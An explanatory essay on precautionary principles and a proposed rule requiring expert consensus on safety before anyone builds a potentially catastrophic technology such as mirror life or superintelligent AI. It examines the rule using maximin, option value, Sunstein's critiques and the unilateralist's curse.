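# Requiring scientific consensus on safety before building technologies that could cause a catastrophe

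## What does the standard require?

The consensus standard forbids building a technology that could cause a catastrophe until the relevant experts broadly agree that it will not. A catastrophe here means a harm so large and lasting that society could not recover from it or compensate for it, with human extinction as the extreme case. The rule has no official text or single author. Some biologists have proposed a version for mirror life (hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones), and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes one for AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

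The standard belongs to a family of rules that lawyers and philosophers call the precautionary principle. These rules call for or permit protective action before a harm is scientifically established. Much of the motivation for them is that regulators often disregarded a possible harm because nobody had proved that the substance in question caused it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Asbestos is the usual example. By the time its link with lung disease was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Sweden's environmental protection act of 1969 was an early attempt to address this problem. Authorities no longer had to demonstrate that an activity would do harm, and could require protective measures or ban it if the risk was not too remote, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy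 Transition*. The principle has since spread into treaties and national constitutions, but it has no single wording, and the OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions.

When the science is unsettled, decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. Risk is a situation in which people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, as an insurer can with house fires. Uncertainty is a situation in which they cannot, even though they may know what the possible outcomes are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "ignorance" for cases in which nobody knows all the possible outcomes. Under risk, people can multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total. They cannot do this under uncertainty because they lack the probabilities, and precautionary rules are one attempt to provide another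 way to choose. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, since a specialist who cannot give an outcome a numerical probability may still be confident that it is unlikely.

### Rio and Wingspread

Most discussions of precaution start from two texts. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which bars governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes definitions built from triple negatives, and this is one of them (lack, not, postponing). Put simply, it means that being unsure is no excuse for doing nothing. This is a modest demand, because the principle names no particular measure and rules out only one argument.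 A government that declines to regulate because regulation would cost too much has not obviously broken it.

In January 1998, 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on the other text at a three-day meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", the statement calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", according to the convenor's account (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). It puts the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also requires an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed, and consideration of every alternative, "including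 no action".

Scholars describe rules like Rio's as weak precaution and rules like Wingspread's as strong precaution. Sachs (2011) writes in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that weak precaution permits regulators to act while the science is unsettled, whereas strong precaution makes some regulation the default response to a serious threat and requires the proponent to overcome that default. Few people object to the weak kind. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts it as a useful truism, though he rejects the strong kind as paralysing, arguing that every option, including inaction, carries some risk.

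The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it falls either on those who say that a technology is dangerous or on those who want to build it. It matters most when neither side has much evidence, because whoever carries the burden then loses. American law has examples of both. Under the chemicals act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance, while the maker of a new drug had to satisfy the regulator before selling it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues that treating a product as safe until someone proves otherwise gives its maker a reason not to look too hard for dangers.

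Moving the burden of proof means that proponents must show safety up to some threshold, just as opponents previously had to show danger up to some threshold. This does not by itself demand certainty, and the encyclopedia calls the belief that it does a common misconception. The threshold has to be chosen separately, and Wingspread does not specify one. Sunstein rightly notes that everything depends on what those with the burden must show.

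### Five parts of the rule

Sachs concedes that strong precaution leaves many details open, including how grave a threat must be, which measure should follow and how much information the proponent owes. Legislators are supposed to settle them. The consensus standard specifies most of these details in five parts: what triggers it, what the proponents must show, whom they must convince, which step it prohibits, and what lifts the prohibition.

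The standard applies only when there is a credible possibility of catastrophe, so it is much narrower than Wingspread, which covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. A detergent that might cause rashes falls under Wingspread but not under the consensus standard. Sunstein grants that no serious version of the precautionary principle applies merely because someone, somewhere, says that a risk deserves attention. Many writers therefore add a de minimis threshold, a level of probability or plausibility below which decision-makers may ignore a possible harm. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, would put the threshold at plausibility. There must be scientific arguments for the threat, for instance from analogy or precedent, but a plausible threat may still be almost impossible. A very low threshold would cover a lot of ordinary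 research, and a high one would bring back the old demand for evidence of danger before anyone acts.

Once the trigger is met, the proponents have to show that the catastrophe will not occur. The nearest official precedent is the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), which calls on proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature to demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the possible adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The consensus standard keeps only the second requirement, so no promised benefit, however large, makes up for missing agreement on safety. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, came even closer to this standard in 2002 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, quoted by Sunstein, when he proposed barring activities with a risk of significant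 damage "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

Taken literally, "will not occur" demands more certainty than any empirical science can provide, and Sachs, who defends strong precaution, rejects zero-risk versions of it as outliers. A usable consensus standard therefore needs to state the level of safety it requires. Even if every specialist in a field agreed that the chance of catastrophe was one in ten thousand, the rule would still have to specify whether that counts as safe.

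The consensus standard requires a technology's proponents to convince the relevant experts as a body that it is safe. Under most strong versions of the precautionary principle, they must convince a regulator, who may be satisfied by one good dossier. A scientific field is usually harder to convince than an agency. At least one official description of precaution also refers to expert agreement. Ekman's *Precautionary principle* quotes a definition from EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, under which a policy or action that might cause harm should not go ahead if there is "still no scientific agreement on the issue". Some versions also require public consent.

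The standard bars building, but a rule could instead bar research, use or funding. A bar on use would come too late for a technology that could escape from the laboratory or do its damage during testing. A bar on research would stop experts from learning what they need to know to agree. Cutting off funding can stop all the other steps at once, including safety studies. According to the encyclopedia's summary, the economist Alan Randall holds that a precautionary remedy should both protect people from the threat and produce more evidence about it. A bar on building does both only if people can study the technology without making it. The line between study and construction is clear for a dam but less so for a microbe or a computer program, because making a small version may be the research.

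A moratorium halts an activity either for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. The consensus standard is the second kind, because the bar lifts only when scientists agree that the technology is safe. A five-year halt ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, and those who want it to continue have to win the argument again, whereas a conditional halt lasts until someone meets the condition, which may never happen. The European Commission tried to guard against that in its 2000 communication on precaution. The OECD lists the communication's requirements, which include keeping precautionary measures open to review as the data improve and naming who is responsible for producing the missing evidence. Without such provisions, a consensus standard could become a permanent ban even though nobody voted for one.

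### Four states of expert opinion

The standard requires a consensus that a technology is safe, which is easy to confuse with the lack of a consensus that it is dangerous. Suppose a company proposes to release an engineered soil bacterium, and a hundred ecologists consider whether it could destroy the world's crops. Ten think it could, forty think it could not, and fifty say the data do not allow a judgement. The company could truthfully say that there is no consensus that the bacterium is dangerous, but there is also no consensus that it is safe. Scientists may not agree that it is dangerous only because too little research has been done. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) make the same point about evidence, that finding no evidence of harm is usually different from finding evidence that there is no harm.

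Expert opinion can be in roughly four states, and the rules come apart mainly in two of them.

| Experts… | Rio (weak) | Wingspread (strong) | Consensus standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree that it is dangerous | Doubt is no longer an issue; ordinary prevention applies | Protective measures, up to a ban | No building |
| agree that it is safe | No measures needed | Building may go ahead | Building may go ahead |
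| disagree | Building may go ahead, but doubt is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures | Protective measures, unless the proponent meets the burden of proof | No building |
| do not know | As for disagreement, if there is a threat of serious damage | As for disagreement, if there is a threat of harm | No building |

The consensus standard permits building in only one of the four cases. Rio does not itself forbid building in any of them, since the principle removes an excuse for inaction but leaves the decision to governments. It is less clear which cases Wingspread forbids, because the measures it calls for need not be bans. Sachs mentions restrictions on use and warning requirements as milder defaults. Wingspread might therefore leave a company two routes that the consensus standard closes. The company might build its bacterium while experts still disagreed, provided that it kept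 the bacterium in a sealed greenhouse, or it might persuade the regulator despite the objections of a sizeable minority of scientists.

The standard gives the same answer in the two lower rows, but they deserve separate treatment. Experts who disagree have usually looked at the question, and an experiment may settle their dispute, whereas experts who do not know may lack even a method for finding out. The bottom row also applies only if somebody has thought of the catastrophe. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, nobody foresaw that these refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, so a consensus standard would have allowed them.

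### Three readings of precaution

Philosophers disagree about what kind of rule a precautionary principle is. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes three readings. It may constrain how people make decisions, for example by limiting which arguments they may use. It may be a decision rule, which selects among the available options. Or it may be an epistemic rule, which requires strong evidence before anyone accepts a new technology as safe. Steel thinks a good precautionary principle does all three.

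The consensus standard looks most like an incomplete decision rule. It removes "build now" from the list of options but gives no way to choose among the others, such as waiting, doing more research or building something else. In this it differs from maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It is closer to a rule by the philosopher Martin Peterson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which excludes any act that has a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than some fixed level. Hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, so Peterson's rule could exclude nearly every act. The consensus standard replaces the zero-probability test with expert judgement, which makes it more practical but considerably less precise.

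As a constraint on how people decide, the standard rules out the argument that nobody has proved the technology dangerous. It also meets Steel's most basic requirement, that scientific uncertainty should not stall the decision, because under uncertainty the answer is always not to build. It fits less well with his demand for proportionality. Steel wants the severity of the precaution to match the plausibility and gravity of the threat, and he prefers the least burdensome measure that is sufficient, whereas the consensus standard fixes the measure in advance. A defender can reply that the standard applies only to the gravest threats, for which the strictest measure is proportionate. This reply addresses gravity but not plausibility, since the standard imposes the same ban whether the catastrophe is likely or far-fetched.

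The standard depends mostly on the epistemic reading. Researchers ordinarily guard mainly against false alarms. They assume that a chemical has no effect until the data strongly suggest one, and accept that they will miss some real effects for a while. Many defenders of precaution want regulators to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real dangers, and the consensus standard goes about as far in that direction as a rule can. The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm object that systematically discounting the evidence on one side distorts a person's picture of the world. That would be a serious problem if the standard told scientists what to believe, but it need not. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for people by dividing the dose that looks acceptable in animals by 100, without believing that people are a hundred times as sensitive. Similarly, a scientist may privately think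 a catastrophe very unlikely and still hold that the field has not shown the technology to be safe.

How much evidence is enough depends partly on values. Two toxicologists with identical data can disagree about whether a substance is safe because one of them is more concerned about missing a poison than about banning a harmless substance. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Steel reports the usual objection, that accepting a hypothesis differs from acting on it, so scientists can do the first and leave the second to politicians. This objection has little force under a consensus standard, because the experts' acceptance lifts the ban, and they will know that when asked whether the technology is safe.

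## Why treat a possible catastrophe differently from other risks?

Governments handle most dangers by weighing them against benefits. Cars kill people every year, but they are useful, so governments tolerate some deaths and reduce them with speed limits and seat belts. The consensus standard allows no such weighing, so its defenders have to explain why catastrophes need a different rule. One difference is that societies survive ordinary accidents and learn from them, so a policy that does well on average will do more good than harm over time. After an extinction, there would be no later benefits to make up for the loss. But this difference does not settle how much benefit a society should give up to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, and the main arguments for special treatment lead to different answers.

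### Maximin under Gardiner's conditions

The simplest special rule is maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted form of it in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein 2024) quotes his example of a choice between two gambles. The first either pays $100 or gets the chooser shot, and the second either pays $50 or gets the chooser a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second. That seems right if nobody knows the probabilities, but the first might be better if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and the slap were almost certain.

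Maximin works badly as a general rule because it ignores everything except the worst case. Sunstein compares an option that yields 10 at best and −5 at worst with another that yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first option, even if the extra unit of loss hardly matters and the five extra units of gain matter a lot. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to situations that meet three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. People must lack reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they must care "very little, if anything" about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they "can hardly accept". Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances and thought the case for it was strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree.

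A catastrophe is unacceptable almost by definition, but the condition about probabilities is controversial. The economist Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that people's choices reveal their beliefs but don't show that those beliefs have any basis. He cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who points out that one could press a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer.

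Sunstein concedes that complete uncertainty is rare. More often, specialists can put bounds on a probability, such as 1 to 5 percent. When extinction is at stake, most technologies would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis even at 1 percent, so maximin adds little. Maximin matters more when the plausible range runs from near zero to alarmingly high, because the analyst's choice of number then determines the result.

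In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. People who avoid risk in this sense give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know exactly how likely those outcomes are, so they could turn down a 1 percent chance of disaster without making any mistake in their arithmetic. But Buchak also shows how to modify the argument so that worst cases get more attention but not all of it, and a large enough benefit could then still justify the danger.

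### When the benefits are very large

The condition about gains is the hardest for Gardiner to satisfy. He uses climate change as an example, on the grounds that the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is said to be manageable for the world economy, especially compared with the damage it might prevent. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care so little about these costs, since aggressive cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. He makes the same objection about artificial intelligence, where eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

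Whether a technology meets this condition depends on what "little" means. If the gains must be small in absolute terms, a technology that might cure most cancers fails. If they need only be small compared with what might be lost, the same technology passes when the possible loss is extinction, but so does every other technology, because any gain looks small compared with extinction. The condition would then exclude nothing, and Gardiner's restricted rule would become maximin for all catastrophes.

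It is more useful to compare building now with building later. Elster thinks maximin is appropriate when the alternatives have the same best outcome, and a delay comes close to meeting this condition if the benefits will still be available afterwards. A society that waits ten years for a cancer cure loses a great deal, but much less than if it never got the cure. So a technology with enormous benefits might meet the condition under a temporary ban, although it could not under a permanent one. Even a temporary ban is hard to defend to patients who will die within the ten years, because they have no tolerable minimum to fall back on and care very much about the gain.

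Sunstein also thinks the principle risks being trivial, since people hardly need it to know that they should spend a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Disputes arise when precaution is expensive, and Gardiner's conditions do not cover many of those cases. Sunstein's own, looser test asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. He notes that regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should not ban it.

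Gardiner applied his maximin principle to genetically modified crops and Elster applied maximin to nuclear power, but Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and instead offers a collection of precautionary practices from navigation. The consensus standard gives some protection against outdated fears, because the prohibition ends once experts agree that a technology is safe. Maximin has no such provision, although people can stop using it when they have reliable probabilities.

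### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle

Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, makes an exception for catastrophes. In *Laws of Fear*, he proposes replacing the precautionary principle with close attention to costs and benefits, plus a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. He gives three reasons for special precautions in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006).

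One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. A chance of one in 100,000 sounds negligible. But if the event would kill eight billion people, the expected loss is 80,000 lives, and a government that faced 80,000 certain deaths would go to great lengths to prevent them. Because this argument relies only on expected value, it supports counting catastrophes in full but gives no reason to stop weighing them against benefits. People can also overestimate risks, since, as Sunstein notes, social influences and peer pressure amplify some fears and reduce others. A catastrophe may get more attention than it deserves because it makes a good film.

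Another reason is that politicians tend to put off precautions without justification, because precautions cost money now and their benefits may not arrive for decades. New technologies create a similar temptation when their profits arrive before their dangers. An automatic rule leaves less room for delay because nobody has to persuade an official to act in time. This is a good argument for making "do not build yet" the default, though it does not settle how hard the default should be to overcome.

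Sunstein's remaining reason, the distinction between risk and uncertainty, is the only one of the three that departs from expected value. When a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more before acting would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he includes AI among his examples. He still counts the costs of precaution, so his principle is weaker than the consensus standard, but he leans towards safety in hard cases. He accepts that societies following this advice will sometimes take too many precautions.

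### Irreversibility and option value

Catastrophes are also irreversible, and economists can show why that matters without assuming that people especially dislike risk. But every loss is irreversible in a sense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that a person who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and that a five-year delay in drilling for Alaskan oil is also permanent. He identifies two meanings that are more useful. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything people might receive in exchange. Others matter because they close off choices, so the relevant quantity is option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible step while people can learn more.

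In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein wants officials who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is to pay for precautions that keep open the choice to prevent it later. He describes this as buying an "option". Similarly, an investor might buy land containing gold that currently costs too much to extract, because the owner can start mining if the cost falls.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an analyst who compares only today's average outcomes will undervalue the flexible choice whenever one option is irreversible and more information will arrive later. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk. For example, a technology might yield 100 if it is safe and lose 10,000 if it is not, with a 1 percent chance of disaster. Delaying it loses 5 and might reveal whether the technology is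 safe.

| Choice | Result if safe (99%) | Result if unsafe (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now | 100 | −10,000 | −1 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if safe | 95 | −5 | 94 |
| Wait, learn nothing, do not build | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | 95 | −10,005 | −6 |

Building now has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1, slightly worse than never building. Waiting and learning whether the technology is safe has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94, because the society keeps almost all the benefit and avoids the disaster. Waiting without learning anything only adds the loss from delay.

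The same calculation works for other numbers. Let *p* be the chance of disaster, *B* the benefit, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of waiting. Building now is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, and waiting for the truth is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*. Waiting is better whenever *c* is less than *pL*, which is 100 in the example. The term (1 − *p*)*B* appears in both expressions and cancels out, so a large benefit weakens the case for waiting only if it raises *c*. Suppose the benefit rises to 10,000 and each delay forfeits 5 percent of it. Then *c* is 500, more than the expected loss of 100 that waiting avoids, and the society does better to build at once.

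The argument holds even if waiting provides quite poor information. If the society builds only after learning that the technology is safe, waiting is still better than never building as long as the chance of learning the truth exceeds about 5 percent. With a safety test that misses one dangerous technology in five, the value of waiting would still be 74. But option value does not support a consensus standard without a research programme, because the decision-maker would lose 5 by waiting, learn nothing and face the same choice again.

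Option value also takes into account what is lost by waiting, which the consensus standard does not. In the example, delay is no longer worthwhile if the chance of disaster falls below one in 2,000, and fuller models of when to build advanced AI also compare what delay loses with what it achieves. Option value doesn't always favour doing nothing, either. Sunstein observes that for climate change "wait and learn" may be the irreversible choice, since some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so people who want to preserve flexibility may need to "act, then learn". Leaving a new technology unbuilt usually preserves the choice, except when something irreplaceable is lost during the wait.

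### When precaution is itself dangerous

Critics charge that strong precaution is paralysing because precautions have dangers of their own. In Sunstein's words, it ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". For example, a ban on a genetically modified crop may prevent ecological damage but also deprive poor people of cheap nutrition. If any threat of harm triggers the rule, it forbids both the crop and the ban.

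A rule that applies only to catastrophes is much less vulnerable to the charge that it would forbid every option, including inaction. Deciding not to build something usually has drawbacks, but it rarely threatens civilisation. The consensus standard also restricts only building, so it cannot literally forbid inaction. But that can make it seem arbitrary, because not building something can also lead to catastrophe. For example, an engineered microbe might stop a pandemic capable of ending civilisation, but might itself spread out of control. The standard forbids building the microbe until experts agree that it is safe, whatever the pandemic does in the meantime.

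*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains how the philosopher Neil Manson takes this objection further. Manson divides every precautionary principle into a type of damage, a required level of knowledge and a remedy. Under what he calls the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic and the knowledge requirement is the weakest possible, so a bare possibility is enough to require the remedy. His criticism resembles a familiar reply to Pascal, who thought the possibility of eternal punishment was reason enough to believe in God. The reply is that God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. Similarly, if the principle requires a ban on a new pesticide, it also forbids that ban, because nobody can rule out that the ban would lead to a famine, then a war, then extinction.

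One reply to Manson's objection is to require more than a bare possibility of catastrophe. Another is Steel's requirement of proportionality, which includes the condition that the cure should not be worse than the disease. Regulators who apply it would judge the ban and the technology by the same standard of evidence. The chain from pesticide ban to extinction is pure speculation, so it would count against the ban only if equally speculative stories counted against the pesticide. These replies defeat the objection in most cases, but not in the case of the pandemic microbe, where both action and inaction could realistically end in catastrophe. There the decision-maker has to weigh how likely and how bad the two outcomes are, which the consensus standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

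In later work, Sunstein objects that prudent regulators should also consider best cases, which may promise "miracles". If a catastrophe counts even though nobody knows its probability, it seems inconsistent to ignore a miracle whose probability is also unknown. When two options have roughly equal downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, he recommends maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

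Defenders of precaution can answer that a society that postpones an enormously beneficial technology can often still have it later, whereas extinction would rule out all future benefits. But this answer depends on the technology remaining available, and it does not help people who needed it sooner.

He also imagines a society facing as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with an equal number of lesser but still terrible hazards with probabilities of up to 90 percent. If the society follows maximin, it will spend heavily on the catastrophes and may have nothing left for the other hazards, even those that are very likely to occur. The consensus standard requires people to refrain from building rather than to spend money, but they still lose the benefits of what they don't build, and those losses would add up quickly if the rule covered hundreds of technologies.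 The standard is practical only if few possibilities qualify as credible catastrophes.

### Which possibilities count

The de minimis threshold is supposed to keep that number small. Gardiner wants his principle to cover only "credible threats", and the philosopher Henry Shue speaks of an "anti-paranoia requirement". Many defenders of precaution also hold that a graver harm needs less evidence to justify action. That makes sense only for threats that have passed the threshold. Otherwise anyone could justify a ban by describing a worse harm, and conspiracy theories about 5G would justify dismantling 5G phone networks.

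Turner and Hartzell point out that a threshold set too high defeats the purpose of precaution. Sunstein notices a related puzzle in Gardiner's account, which applies only when people lack reliable probabilities but requires them to ignore unrealistic outcomes, which they can't identify without judging how probable those outcomes are.

Both difficulties shrink if the evidence can be rough. Scientists may know that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.001 and 10 percent without a good reason to choose a number within that range. Knowing this much justifies taking the threat seriously but does not support a cost-benefit analysis. Gardiner's condition should therefore require only that people lack probabilities precise and trustworthy enough to act on, even if they have a rough idea of them. Evidence that a threat is realistic might include a known mechanism for the harm, a similar event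 in the past, or several independent studies with similar findings. Some regulators also set numerical limits on the acceptable chance of a disaster, but a threshold of this kind does not require a numerical limit.

A harder problem is how to respond to doubts about the evidence itself. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a probability of 10 percent, but experts think there is only a 20 percent chance that the model is sound. Multiplying the two gives 2 percent, so doubts about the model make the threat look smaller. Carter and Peterson think this is backwards, since a poorly understood danger seems to call for more caution. The disagreement partly disappears if people specify which outcome they mean. If a model predicts at most one metre of sea-level rise, doubts about the model are a reason to take a two-metre rise more seriously. But if two metres is already the worst case that scientists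 consider realistic after allowing for their doubts, weak evidence for it is a reason to worry less about it.

This solution works best where scientists have a good idea of the realistic worst case. They can estimate the physical limits on sea level, but a new technology may have effects that nobody has identified, and weak evidence of danger may mean only that few people have looked for it. A consensus standard should therefore require much less agreement to impose a prohibition than to lift it. If the prohibition applied only when most experts thought a technology dangerous, the standard would miss the cases in which they do not know. A more sensible trigger seems to be a well-argued account of how the technology could cause a catastrophe, which other scientists have examined and cannot refute.

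### Can precaution allow any trade-offs?

Even with a good threshold, a precautionary rule may conflict with other principles of rational choice. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that it does. Critics objected that his proofs assumed people can rank every pair of outcomes, which they often can't do under deep uncertainty or when the values at stake are too different to compare. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves stronger versions of his results without that assumption.

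One of these theorems concerns a rule that rejects whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe and permits both if they are equally likely to. Suppose two plans each carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 1.5 percent chance of killing half of humanity and a 0.5 percent chance of killing everyone. The second has a 0.5 percent chance of killing half and a 1.5 percent chance of killing everyone. The rule permits both plans, but anyone who wants the worse outcome to be less likely must choose the first. A defender of the rule can avoid this problem without giving up much by dropping the part about equal likelihoods, and Stewart acknowledges that some might.

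His other theorem is harder to avoid. It concerns a weaker rule, under which people should reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in a comparable catastrophe and neither chance is negligible. This rule is inconsistent with allowing that much extra danger in even one case, for instance because the option also makes a very good outcome more likely. The two statements nearly contradict each other on their face, so the theorem does not prove that precaution is irrational. But it does show that anyone who adopts the rule must hold that no improvement in the good outcomes, however great, could justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe. The consensus standard involves a similar commitment, because it bars a technology without considering its benefits.

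Stewart explores a way to keep both kinds of reasoning by applying them in sequence. Decision-makers first keep every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. They then choose the remaining option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose waiting would teach nothing about the technology that yields 100 or loses 10,000, so the choice is between building it and never building it. If reasonable estimates of the chance of disaster run from 0.1 to 5 percent, building has an expected value of 89.9 on the most optimistic estimate and −405 on the most pessimistic, while not building is always worth 0. Both options pass the first step, and the second step selects not building.

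The result changes if experts narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. Building is then worth at least 49.5 on every estimate, so not building fails the first step and precaution never applies. The result also changes if the range stays wide but the benefit rises from 100 to 2,000, since building is then worth 1,400 even on the most pessimistic estimate. Under this procedure, precaution decides the matter only when reasonable estimates disagree about whether building is better, and a large enough benefit can still justify building even when the range is wide.

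The philosopher Paul Bartha and several coauthors, including Steel, would instead avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected value among the remaining options, which is close to what the consensus standard does. Some evidence suggests that many people think this way about fairness. In experiments that Sunstein cites, participants choosing how to distribute goods mostly preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum, over either the highest average overall or the highest possible minimum. Sunstein takes this as indirect support for rejecting maximin, but it also lends some support to a rule that protects humanity from catastrophe first and then lets people pursue other benefits. The comparison is imperfect, because the experimenters could guarantee the minimum, whereas no real policy brings the chance of catastrophe to zero.

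### Versions that survive

A consensus standard that applies whenever a catastrophe is merely possible fails because, as Manson objects, it would also forbid the precautions it requires. With a plausibility threshold the standard is defensible, but the best argument for it depends on what waiting would achieve. If research is likely to show whether a technology is safe, option value supports a temporary ban even when the benefits are enormous, provided that most of them will still be available afterwards and the losses from the delay are not too large. If research is unlikely to show this, the defender must rely on maximin instead. Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin justifies a long ban only for a technology whose benefits people could do without or get in some safer way.

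The requirement is hardest to defend when it indefinitely bans a technology with large benefits that nothing else could provide. Supporters of such a ban have to accept that no benefit could ever compensate for the danger, which they may well believe about human extinction. Even they need an exception for cases where not building the technology is comparably dangerous, because the ban then no longer guarantees anyone a minimally acceptable outcome.

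## Why ask for expert consensus, and what would count as one?

The people who build a technology usually know more about it than anyone else, but they also hope to gain from it, which is a drawback when they judge whether it is safe. Even builders who cared only about the common good would take too many harmful steps if each could act alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten laboratories could each release a mosquito whose altered genes would spread through the wild population, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one releases the mosquito. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's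 curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. With *N* independent actors who each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 92 percent for fifty laboratories.

One overly optimistic laboratory is enough to release the mosquito, while a laboratory that is too pessimistic stays out and changes nothing. This is a problem even though no laboratory in the example is greedy, and even if their errors don't lean towards optimism. Auctions have a similar problem, because the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win it. Bostrom and colleagues also mention Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed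 large areas of farmland.

How often people go wrong depends on how clearly bad the step is. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16 percent chance of judging the step good, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about 50 percent. If the true value is −3, the chance is only about 1 percent even with ten actors. So the curse is weakest for steps that look terrible to everyone, but steps with a small chance of catastrophe seldom do. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that there is little data on such risks, so people have to rely on models and may reach very different conclusions.

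The formula overstates the problem when actors share their mistakes. Ten laboratories that all trust the same flawed study will err together or not at all, so the chance of a release stays close to 5 percent. Armstrong adds that existing institutions often deal with the curse. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch any dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. When critics challenged researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous to study them, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those procedures were adequate for ordinary laboratory hazards but had not been designed for a possible pandemic.

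### Deferring to other people

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share their data and reasoning, although this takes time, may spread dangerous information and may not bring them to agreement. They can also correct for their own optimism by estimating what the step is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, an actor who knows that one other person could take the step should act only if their own estimate of its value is at least 0.54. With three others, the threshold rises to 1. Or the actors can keep their own opinions and let the group decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow the law or hold a majority vote. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the unilateralist's curse, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. The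 consensus standard also separates opinion from action, but it gives the decision to experts.

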